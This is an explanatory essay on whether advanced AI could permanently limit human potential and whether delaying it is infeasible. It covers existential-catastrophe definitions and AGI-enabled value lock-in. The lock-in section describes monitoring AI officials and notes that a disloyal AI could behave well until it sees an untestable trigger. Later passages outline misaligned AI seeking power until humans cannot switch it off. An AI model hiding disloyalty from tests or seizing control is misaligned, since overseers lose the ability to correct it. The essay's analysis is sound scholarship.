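# Could Advanced AI Permanently Limit Human Potential, and Is Delaying It Politically Infeasible?

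## The question and the argument in outline

Could advanced artificial intelligence (AI) permanently limit human potential? If so, could governments and companies delay building it for as long as safety required?

*Human potential* means the range of good long-run futures still open to humanity and its descendants. Extinction would eliminate all of those futures, and most would be lost if humanity survived but remained permanently stuck in a much worse condition. Philosophers call an event that causes either outcome an "existential catastrophe".

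For years, many of the people who worried most about advanced AI dismissed slowing it down as unrealistic. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that her colleagues were willing to plan the design of a perfectly benevolent machine mind but thought it delusional to ask people to stop building dangerous ones. The mood has since shifted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that company leaders were calling for a slower pace. But many people still think a long delay is infeasible, and they draw large conclusions from that.

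### The argument

In steps, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI could permanently limit human potential.
2. Transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) is likely within about ten years.
3. Indefinite delay is politically infeasible.
4. So humanity's long-run course will probably depend on how people build AI in the coming years.

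Claims 1 to 3 are the premises from which people infer claim 4. "Indefinite delay" means a stop with no end date, lasting until some condition holds or for ever. "Politically infeasible" means that the relevant people would be unlikely to achieve and sustain such a stop even if they seriously tried.

Premise 1 uses the word "could," so someone who puts the chance of permanent loss at 5% can accept it. Premise 3 concerns only a stop with no end date, so someone can accept it and still believe that a five-year pause is achievable. Claim 4 is that very good and very bad long-run futures are both still possible, and that decisions about AI over the next several years will do a lot to determine which one people get.

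Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) makes a well-known related argument, with six premises about what will happen by 2070. People will be able to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals of their own accord, and will have strong incentives to do so. Building such systems with the goals their makers intended will be much harder than building "misaligned" ones, with the wrong goals, that still look attractive to use. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans; this will scale up until humanity as a whole has lost control; and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument follows a single route to disaster and concludes that the disaster will happen. The four-step argument has a broader first premise, which any way AI might do lasting damage would support, and a milder conclusion.

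Carlsmith also made each premise conditional on the ones before it, as the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) notes in a footnote to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Doing the same is useful here. Premise 3 is then about holding back a technology that could do permanent damage and is less than about ten years off, rather than AI in general. That could be easier, because governments agree more readily about a plain danger, or harder, because they have very little time.

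The conditional reading also gives a way to estimate the probability that all the premises are true. Suppose someone gives premise 1 a probability of 0.8, premise 2 a probability of 0.7 if premise 1 is true, and premise 3 a probability of 0.9 if both are true. The probability that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about one half. These numbers are invented, but a person can be fairly confident in each premise and still much less confident that all three are true.

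### What the technical terms mean

The term *transformative AI* comes from Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His rough definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which a system can satisfy in any of these ways:

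- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can perform, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

These tests all concern the AI's effects, so they don't require it to be conscious, to resemble a human mind, or even to be good at most things.

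*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is less demanding and means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. A superintelligence would almost certainly be transformative, but transformative AI need not be superintelligent, as Karnofsky's surveillance example shows. This leaves a small gap in the argument, because premise 2 is about transformative AI, whereas many of the fears behind premise 1 are about AGI or superintelligence. In principle, systems too narrow to threaten anyone's long-run future could bring about a second industrial revolution.

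Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, uses the term "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work by itself for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. This is more demanding than Karnofsky's standard for transformative AI, so a forecast that powerful AI is close implies that transformative AI is close too.

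Developers make such systems mostly by *training* neural networks rather than writing the abilities in by hand. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable numerical settings. During training, a computer gives the network an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, measures how far the network's guess is from the right answer, and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an astronomical number of times. In later stages, developers reward the network for finishing tasks or for giving answers that people prefer. Amodei compares this process to growing something rather than building it. The comparison explains much of the worry, because the people who train a system can be surprised by what they get.

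*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI, supplied by specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable system. Their effects multiply. If a treaty froze the amount of compute anyone may use for training, but researchers doubled its efficiency every year (a rate made up for this example), then after three years the permitted chips could train a system that would have needed eight times as much compute when the treaty began. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would therefore restrict some AI research as well as hardware.

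If AI systems do more and more of the AI research, algorithmic progress speeds up as the systems improve. The end point is a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic held in June 2026 that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

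### Caring about the very long run

Claim 4 is a forecast, and it leads to advice only when combined with a view about what matters. That view is usually *longtermism*, which holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The online essay *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* divides longtermism into three claims: future people have moral worth, there could be astronomically many of them, and people alive now can affect how things go for them.

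According to *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), life on Earth could survive for millions of years, and life in space plausibly for trillions. Writing is around 5,000 years old, so a million years is two hundred times the length of recorded history. If an event in the next decade could determine some important feature of even the first million years, then on the longtermist view it would matter more than nearly anything else a government deals with.

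Many philosophers don't accept this. Some deny that adding happy people makes the world better, and on their view much of the extra weight disappears. But claim 4 doesn't depend on longtermism, because a transition that begins within ten years would affect people who are already alive and have an ordinary interest in how it goes.

### Who accepts which premise

At least two papers support premise 1. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, though it doesn't claim that anyone is likely to build one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a permanent loss of human influence without a takeover, as machines displace people from one social function after another. Thorstad, however, argues that the leading case for expecting AI to seize power fails, because an agent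 can find power useful without wanting it enough to disempower humanity for it. Premise 1 could survive this objection, which addresses only one argument for it. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) is also skeptical, and treats predictions that AI will wipe people out and predictions that it will eliminate all jobs as equally extreme.

The most confident supporters of premise 2 work at AI companies. Amodei thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away and sees a very strong chance that it will arrive within the next few. Doubters often question whether AGI would transform society at all, rather than when it will arrive. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that this dispute is largely a philosophical one about how technology changes the world, and that facts about the machines themselves won't resolve it.

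The split is sharper on premise 3. Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, go further. In *The future of AI is already written*, they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but never turn back. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, and Grace points out that people hold back from valuable technologies all the time. *The Closing Window* (2026) complicates both positions by treating feasibility as something that changes. Restraint requires greater sacrifices as societies come to depend on AI, so premise 3 might be false now but become true in five years.

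Some critics of Claim 4 accept all the claims above it. One might think that intelligent life will end up pursuing much the same goals however it starts out, perhaps through moral reflection or competition for survival. Or one might think the far future is too unpredictable for anything people do now to have a lasting, foreseeable effect. The Mechanize founders hold that the course of civilisation is already more or less fixed, which would mean that how people build AI in the coming years hardly affects it. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to them, Luke Drago (2025) rejects this determinism and holds that people can still steer which technologies come first.

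### Two conclusions

People who accept the argument draw two different lessons from it, and treating them as one causes a lot of confusion.

The *weak conclusion* is to prepare for AI to arrive. On this view, nobody should rely entirely on a delay, so governments, companies and researchers should start preparing now for the problems that advanced AI will bring. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why it would be a mistake to leave all of that work to later, more capable AI. For instance, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. Others could not then ask a superintelligence to restore the balance, because the same group would control it. Preparing can include limited delays. One proposal is an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for a while, so that people have time to think about how to govern what lies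 there.

The *strong conclusion* is that nobody should try to slow AI down. Its supporters give two reasons, only one of which depends on premise 3. Some say that the attempt is futile. Others say that delay would be harmful even if it worked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stresses how much the elderly and the gravely ill stand to gain from superintelligence, and *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* adds that never building transformative AI might also forfeit enormous value in the far future. Barnett and colleagues give both reasons but rely mostly on the second, since they concede that delaying AI "may be possible" and want to hasten it anyway for the sake of cures and abundance.

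Whether either conclusion follows from claim 4 is a separate question from whether the premises are true. Grace suspects that many people reach the strong conclusion through a bad mental habit, moving from the thought that a stall can't last forever to the thought that it can't last long enough to be worthwhile. Someone can accept premise 3 without making that move. Despite his talk of untenability, Amodei wants to spend a few years denying autocracies the chips they need, so that democracies can use the lead to build more carefully. His company has since gone further, writing in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

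## What it means to limit human potential permanently

Premise 1 covers extinction and also futures in which people survive, perhaps in great numbers and some comfort. Deciding which of those futures count as a permanent loss requires a definition.

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

In the best-known definition, from his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom describes an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He includes the word "premature" because physics won't let any civilisation last for ever, so dying out eventually can't be a catastrophe in itself.

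Bostrom sorted the possible catastrophes into four classes, defined in relation to *technological maturity*, the point at which a civilisation has close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could feasibly achieve.

- *Human extinction:* humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation:* humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and never recovers, or because progress levels off.
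- *Flawed realisation:* humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is hopelessly bad and beyond repair.
- *Subsequent ruination:* humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Stagnation and flawed realisation could both happen without anyone dying violently. A civilisation that levelled off somewhat above today's and stayed there would have stagnated permanently, though most people don't picture this when they hear "catastrophe".

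In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The destruction need not be total. Ord leaves the threshold vague but requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", in a passage reproduced in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. He recognises three forms: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form.

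He then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. EA Forum's *Dystopia*, an encyclopedia entry, gives examples:

- Nobody wants an *undesired* dystopia. In a toy case by the blogger Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but no one can safely be the first to stop.
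- Some people want an *enforced* dystopia and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
- Most people want a *desired* dystopia. Ord's examples include a world that for ever fails to notice some serious injustice, and one in which people replace themselves with machines that, unknown to them, can't feel anything.

### Catastrophe as a loss of expected value

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) point out that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe is awkward to apply if a totalitarian regime takes over the world and people have only a slight chance of ever escaping it. If the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe and humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent after all. If it doesn't count, the term leaves out an event that people have the same reasons to prevent.

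They solve this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected value*. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability.

That requires putting numbers on how good different futures are. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggests counting one future as twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better one and extinction in a few hundred years is exactly as good as a guarantee of the worse one. We can apply this scale, with invented numbers, to a case in which a government uses AI to seize control of the whole world in an afternoon without killing anyone.

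| Future | Value | Chance before the takeover | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing civilisation | 100 | 50% | 5% |
| Free but mediocre civilisation | 40 | 20% | 5% |
| The regime lasts as long as humanity does | 10 | 20% | 80% |
| Early extinction | 0 | 10% | 10% |

Before the takeover, the expected value of the future is 50 + 8 + 2 + 0 = 60. Afterwards it is 5 + 2 + 8 + 0 = 15. The takeover removes three quarters of the expected value, although it kills nobody and doesn't make extinction more likely. A pandemic that kills a billion people and changes the four chances to 48%, 20%, 21% and 11% lowers the expected value only from 60 to about 58. The pandemic is far worse for the people alive at the time, but it isn't an existential catastrophe.

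Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, judges whether a loss is "a large fraction" by comparing it with the loss from immediate, painless extinction, and thinks a threshold of either 50% or 90% would be reasonable. The invented takeover meets the 50% threshold but not the 90% one, so whether the label applies is partly a matter of convention.

Ord and Bostrom speak of lost "potential" instead, and Greaves asks what that could mean. If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, the takeover has destroyed no potential, because there is still a 5% chance of a flourishing civilisation. If it means the value people could expect if they acted as well as possible from now on, many of the worst scenarios don't count as losses of potential, since dictatorships last because people don't act that way. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is just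 expected value, which means a good future is "still open" only to the extent that it is still likely.

### Permanent losses that fall short of catastrophe

Premise 1 is about limiting human potential, and something can limit it for ever without destroying most of it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) separates the two effects with some simple algebra. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. An action that moves P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁ changes overall expected value by

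(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The part before the plus sign is the effect of changing how likely catastrophe is, and the part after it is the effect of changing how good the future is if civilisation survives. In the paper's example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would cut that chance to zero, but it would also permanently make rule more authoritarian and reduce cultural diversity, which would make civilisation 5% worse at every later time. If K₀ is 100 and there are no other dangers, the sum is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (−5) = −4, so the government would make the future worse in expectation even though it would prevent an existential risk.

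Losses of 5% hardly matter if nearly every likely future is either close to ideal or close to worthless. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, defends a weaker form of this view, arguing that most things that could become permanent and pull the future away from the best outcomes would leave less than a tenth of its value. The paper's main counterargument is that groups with different values may divide up the resources of space, in which case the future's total value could fall almost anywhere between the extremes. Nobody can now settle how common such in-between futures are, but if they are common, premise 1 is easier to satisfy than the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

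### Four hard cases

Humanity would have stagnated permanently by Bostrom's definition if everyone always lived as well as the richest people in the richest countries do today, but no one ever made another discovery or settled beyond Earth. Ord agrees that merely locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if humanity could have done far better. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, even though the child may not suffer at the time.

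This world counts as a smaller loss on the expected-value reading. Suppose that it is worth 40, like the mediocre civilisation in the table. That is 60% below a flourishing civilisation but only a third below the 60 that people could expect beforehand, and a loss of a third does not reach even the lower of Greaves's thresholds. Cotton-Barratt and Ord noticed this difference, pointing out that Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the most optimistic future it could reach, so that failing to achieve something wonderful is itself a catastrophe.

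The right number may not be 40. A classical utilitarian, who counts only total happiness minus suffering, might put it near zero, because a civilisation spread across the galaxy could contain so much more happiness. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a richer version of the comfortable world, with a hundred billion happy and free people at any one time and science still advancing. It reports the intuition that a guarantee of this future is at least as good as a 0.1% chance of any other, however wonderful, with painless extinction otherwise. Anyone who shares that intuition must think the best possible future is at most a thousand times as good. Within that limit, settling for the comfortable world could forfeit a third of the available value, if the best future is one and a half times as good, or 99%, if it is a hundred times as good.

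In another case, AI systems run everything and look after people well, but people have no say and no way to regain one. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats a version of this as an existential catastrophe: a superintelligence takes over, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves humans as humans have conserved giant pandas. This counts as a catastrophe because the future has almost no value, not because humans have lost control. If the same AI created a galaxy full of valuable things, the expected-value reading would show no large loss. People who value self-government for its own sake will object, but they can express that objection within the theory by assigning a low value to any future without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) avoids the calculation by listing permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse.

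Ord explicitly excludes "new dark ages", however terrible, from existential catastrophes if humanity comes out of them. This exclusion would cover a brutal regime that falls after 500 years, which is 0.05% of a million years. On the expected-value reading, whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe depends on the odds of escape at the start. If escape looked very unlikely, it was one, and the regime's fall was what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which there is much more expected value than before. With the invented numbers, expected value would drop from 60 to 15 and then, if the old prospects returned in full, climb back to 60. This seems right, because people facing the takeover should treat it as a threat to the whole future, even if humanity later recovers.

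Finally, AI successors might replace humanity and flourish. Bostrom and Ord both allow for this. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Bostrom's remark that biological species is no guide to what people have reason to value, and Ord's that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. Greaves adds that the successors must share the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter, but then relaxes this condition because even machines without feelings could create other beings whose lives go well. The danger is that an outsider might be unable to tell flourishing successors from the unfeeling machines Ord describes.

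How the replacement happens also matters. Successors who killed eight billion people and then built a splendid civilisation would have caused human extinction but, on these definitions, no existential catastrophe. That is a good reason to distinguish the two terms, and to remember that avoiding existential catastrophe isn't the only thing that matters.

### Whose values count?

All these verdicts depend on judgments about what is worth having. *Democratising Risk* describes existential risk studies as a relatively small field, so a critic can fairly ask whether other people share its members' idea of a good future.

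The objection is strongest against the idea of a desired dystopia. One of Ord's examples is a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion, which a believer in that religion might call the fulfilment of human potential. People also disagree for secular reasons. A civilisation of unfeeling machines appals most people, but someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering may see no catastrophe in it, because nothing there can suffer. Greaves mentions a few writers who think an early end to humanity would be good because of what people do to other animals.

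One reply is to leave the values open. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" refers to whatever we care about and want in the world. Almost anyone can then use the definition, but "we" is left undefined, and two people can agree on the wording while disagreeing about which events it covers. A purely descriptive definition would avoid this problem, but according to Greaves, the only one available is premature extinction, which is too narrow.

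A better reply is that people with very different values reject many of the same futures. Greaves expects that even those who don't think extinction would be enormously bad will count some other scenarios, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover, as existential catastrophes. People agree less about whether to reject more pleasant futures. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on anything that fixed particular values in place.

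People can also value the ability to change course. A believer who suspects that her church might be wrong about something has a reason not to lock in its present teaching for a million years, even if she hopes that everyone will be persuaded of it. This argument won't persuade someone who is certain of their views, but it means that premise 1 need not depend on any one picture of utopia, as long as its defenders rely on cases like permanent tyranny and not too heavily on cases like the comfortable plateau.

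### Can anyone know that a loss is permanent?

Greaves considers a definition on which an event is an existential catastrophe only if it actually causes the loss of most of the future's value. On that definition, people living under a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown could not say for certain that an existential catastrophe had happened, only that the probability was about 99%.

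The expected-value reading requires only that a good future has become much less likely, which someone can judge without waiting for the end of history. But it leaves open whose probabilities should count. Greaves explores this with a story called "Secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship takes over the world and advanced AI makes it impossible to overthrow, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably goes on hoping forever. The catastrophe surely happened at the takeover, even though nobody outside the inner circle could tell.

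Now suppose that someone leaks the secret. The public's expectations for the future collapse, though the leak itself does no harm. It would still count as an existential catastrophe if the term meant any event whose discovery should make people much more pessimistic. Greaves avoids this by asking what difference the event itself makes to how things go, holding its causes fixed. By that test, the takeover is the catastrophe and the leak only reveals it. Another option is to use the objective chance of recovery, which was already close to zero before anyone found out.

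This answers the conceptual worry, but a practical one remains. Whoever decides whether to allow a dangerous technology needs an estimate of how long a bad outcome would last. That estimate depends on what would make the outcome last, and nobody has ever been able to check a forecast about the next million years.

### Does the notion presuppose that more is better?

Much of the writing on existential risk emphasizes trillions of years and billions of worlds, which can suggest that potential is mostly a matter of size. Greaves notes that early extinction would naturally count as enormously bad under *totalism*, the view that a world's goodness, as far as welfare goes, is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. It is much less clear that extinction would be so bad under *person-affecting* views, which hold roughly that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone.

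One objection to "more is better" is that value has a ceiling, so a reasonably large and happy civilisation is already close to as good as things can get. *Beyond Existential Risk* finds this intuitive but points out an unwelcome consequence. Badness doesn't seem to have a limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. With roughly 10²² star systems within reach, the worst possible future would then be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Anyone who gave that worst future more than a one in 10²² chance would have to conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation.

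However, the definitions don't require totalism, because someone can take "value" to mean the quality of life or the justice of institutions and ignore population size. If some power in 1800 had made the world's institutions permanent, including slavery, it would have permanently limited human potential even if the population never grew.

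## How advanced AI could make a worse future permanent

Many people in 1800 would have liked to make slavery permanent, but none of them could. They grew old and died, their children disagreed with them, and rebels and rival states opposed them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove nearly all of these obstacles.

They call a feature of the world *locked in* from a certain moment if there was real uncertainty about its long-run outcome before then and much less afterwards. Other features of the world can still change. They are mostly concerned with values. After a *global value lock-in*, everyone with power holds values from a small part of the range that was once possible, and nobody with different values is likely to gain power again.

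If AGI were at least as cheap as human workers, a regime could use it to keep an exact record of its own values, act on them faithfully, and stop anyone from interfering. The AGI wouldn't need to be superintelligent.

### Keeping a record of values

A regime that wants to last has to tell future officials what it wants, even in situations its founders never imagined. Written instructions are a poor way to do this. People still consult the Bible, but its writers recorded too little for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies create. With AGI, a regime could store a mind instead of a text. The mind might be a *whole-brain emulation*, a working digital copy of someone's brain, or an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about hard cases. Officials could start it up centuries later, describe a problem and ask for a ruling. The philosopher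 William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, rather than leaving it to the Supreme Court.

A digital mind is a long string of bits (zeros and ones), so a regime can copy it exactly and repair any damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the majority value at each position. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of having a given bit wrong when someone checks it, a far higher error rate than that of real hardware. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With nine, it is wrong about once in 80 million times. The error rate falls exponentially with the number of copies, while the storage needed rises only in proportion.

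The same method protects a mind while it is running. Several machines perform each part of the calculation, and the most common answer goes on to the next part. A calculation with *w* operations then needs a total number of operations proportional to *w* × log *w*, which stays manageable even when *w* is huge.

This assumes the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the regime would also spread copies around the world and replace any it lost.

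### Acting on the values faithfully

A perfect record of the constitution is useless if officials stop caring about it. Human officials always have other desires, such as survival and status. AI officials might pursue only the regime's goals, but building them would require solving the *alignment problem*, the still unsolved problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend.

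Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would find AI alignment easier than today's companies do. Its AI would need to be only about as capable as people, and the regime could use slow, expensive methods because it could ban less careful rivals. A rough match with the founders' values might also be enough, because a founder might well prefer one mostly like-minded AI to a hundred generations of human heirs.

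An AI official that starts out loyal may not stay loyal. Error correction protects stored data from damage, but it can't stop a properly working mind from changing its views. Officials have to keep learning about the world, and if an AI's values are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning might occasionally shift them. Its concepts may shift too. An AI whose job is to preserve democracy could end up preserving something else as its idea of democracy changes.

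Finnveden and colleagues don't try to show that this never happens. Instead, they describe ways to keep the institution steady when individual systems drift:

- It could often reset its AI officials to an earlier, thoroughly tested state, so that none of them has long to change.
- Before an important decision, it could start up many fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently, and see whether they agree.
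- It could have relatively unchanged copies supervise the ones that have learned a lot, and approve each new idea or design.
- It could test systems in simulated crises that they can't distinguish from real ones, and examine their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

One known gap in the tests is that a disloyal AI could behave well until it saw a signal the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. The regime would have to rely on reading the AI's internal workings, or on watching it especially closely whenever something unprecedented happened.

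A regime that was frightened enough of its values drifting could forbid philosophy, or even stop all technological progress, to prevent new questions from arising. It might then be unable to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, but that is about a billion years away. These methods would suppress good reasons for changing one's mind along with bad ones. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that moral reflection might lead nearly everyone to similar conclusions. In that case, only regimes that refused to reflect could lock in something very different, and they hope few regimes would refuse.

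### Preventing disruption

Suppose this regime has no military or economic rival. Natural disasters would be a small threat. Ord puts the natural risk of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 this century, and at that rate humanity would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilisation should do much better, because germs can't infect machines. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions kill mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and machines can run on nuclear power instead.

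People are harder to guard against, and the crudest solution is to assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, eight advanced AI chips, which together may match the processing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent. Watching one person round the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, much more than the world economy produces per head. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Even at the slowest rate, the annual cost would fall to about $2,400 in twenty years. Current chip designs are approaching physical limits, so prices might not fall that fast, but AGI could also make the regime far richer.

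Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a regime would need so much surveillance. It might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from leaving for parts of space it doesn't control. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage if one institution runs everything.

### Why earlier regimes fell

History seems to be strong evidence against this, because no government has lasted anywhere near a million years. Finnveden and colleagues respond by examining why earlier governments fell.

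Foreign powers have destroyed many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after twelve years because it lost a war. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost entirely suppressed guns while it was isolated, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no foreign threats. AI does less to remove foreign threats than any other source of instability, because someone has to unite the world first. But a world government has been technologically feasible for only a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence that one will never appear.

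Ageing and death force every regime to find new leaders, who may want different things. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems don't age, and medical research by AI might stop humans from ageing too. It's unclear how much this would matter. An analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would have held power for only about four more years without ageing, presumably because dictators usually lose power for other reasons first.

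New technologies and ways of organising society have favoured new values. Farming brought large groups of people together and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These upheavals would end at technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent, but they might stop changing values sooner. A new technology changes who rules only if rival groups are matched evenly enough for the one whose values suit it to pull ahead. A dominant regime with unlimited loyal workers could adopt the technology and keep its old values.

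Finally, many regimes have fallen to their own people. Coups usually succeed because soldiers and police join in or stand aside, which they couldn't do if AI systems had replaced them. Rebels have sometimes beaten forces that stayed loyal, but this becomes implausible if the regime is strong enough. A government that nobody can overthrow by force could still be democratic and let people vote it out.

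### How long a lock-in could last

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about preserving records and preventing disruption are solid. They are less sure that an institution could stay faithful to its values, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a regime could achieve it by stagnating completely. To last billions or trillions of years, it would also have to leave Earth, survive unexpected physical events, and perhaps deal with aliens. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they describe the arguments as fairly robust support for a probability of at least 20%.

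These estimates cover only what people could build with AGI. Perhaps almost nobody would set up a system that they couldn't change if they had second thoughts. But lock-in might not take much deliberate effort. Values could stop changing on their own once there were no new technologies, people stopped dying, and AI systems served every goal equally well.

Even a small annual chance of lock-in makes it likely eventually if it persists. If the chance of entering a lasting state is 0.1% each year, the total chance is about 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.99% over ten thousand. The annual chance might fall, but if it fell to almost nothing and stayed there, something would already have made the world stable in at least that respect.

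People could also have respectable motives for lock-in, such as ensuring that nobody ever uses a weapon capable of ending civilisation, or protecting basic rights for good. Such a lock-in might even prevent worse ones.

### Lasting effects without a single world regime

MacAskill accepts most of this argument but thinks "lock-in" is an awkward term, because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. A ruler might be able to change course but never want to. MacAskill prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*. An event has persistently path-dependent effects if history could easily have gone otherwise, if the effects last for a good fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if they predictably change how good the future is. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence arrived, its system of government might change many times, but which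 country became dominant could still make a difference a million years later.

He also describes ways that values could persist. A ruler who could choose the preferences of every new citizen, human or digital, wouldn't need to spy on anyone, because the citizens would sincerely support the regime. Values could also become fixed in a free society. If moral progress depends on young people questioning what their elders believe, well-meaning parents who could design their children's values might end it. People may also become able to edit their own minds, and a religious zealot could use this to make himself unable to doubt.

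A regime could become permanent gradually. In MacAskill's example, a world government that can hold power for 10 years uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Seven such periods would total 1,270 years. But with a 10% chance of losing power in each period, the government would have a less than even chance of surviving all seven, and its chance of survival would keep falling towards zero with further periods. To last, it would have to keep lowering that risk as well as planning further ahead, which loyal AI officials are supposed to make possible.

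MacAskill also expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If someone now thinks the long-run future is equally likely to be excellent or worthless, a fall of a third would leave them about 79% sure of one or the other by 2100. MacAskill's figure is a personal judgment, not the output of a model, and it assumes that AGI will probably arrive this century and speed up technological progress enormously.

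Lasting stability could preserve good values as well as bad ones. There are at least three ways AI could lead to stability that preserves bad values.

### Losing control to misaligned AI

In Carlsmith's argument, misaligned systems look useful enough to deploy, and some of them go on to seek power. People would gradually hand over authority in research, infrastructure and defence, until there were too many systems doing too much for anyone to switch them off. The systems could then use the methods of lock-in to protect their own goals.

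Finnveden and colleagues think the difficulty of alignment is not a good reason to doubt lock-in. A dictator might be unable to build a permanent regime with AI that won't obey. But if people never learn to align AI and keep building more of it, and more capable versions, the likely result is a world ruled by misaligned AI rather than one that carries on as usual.

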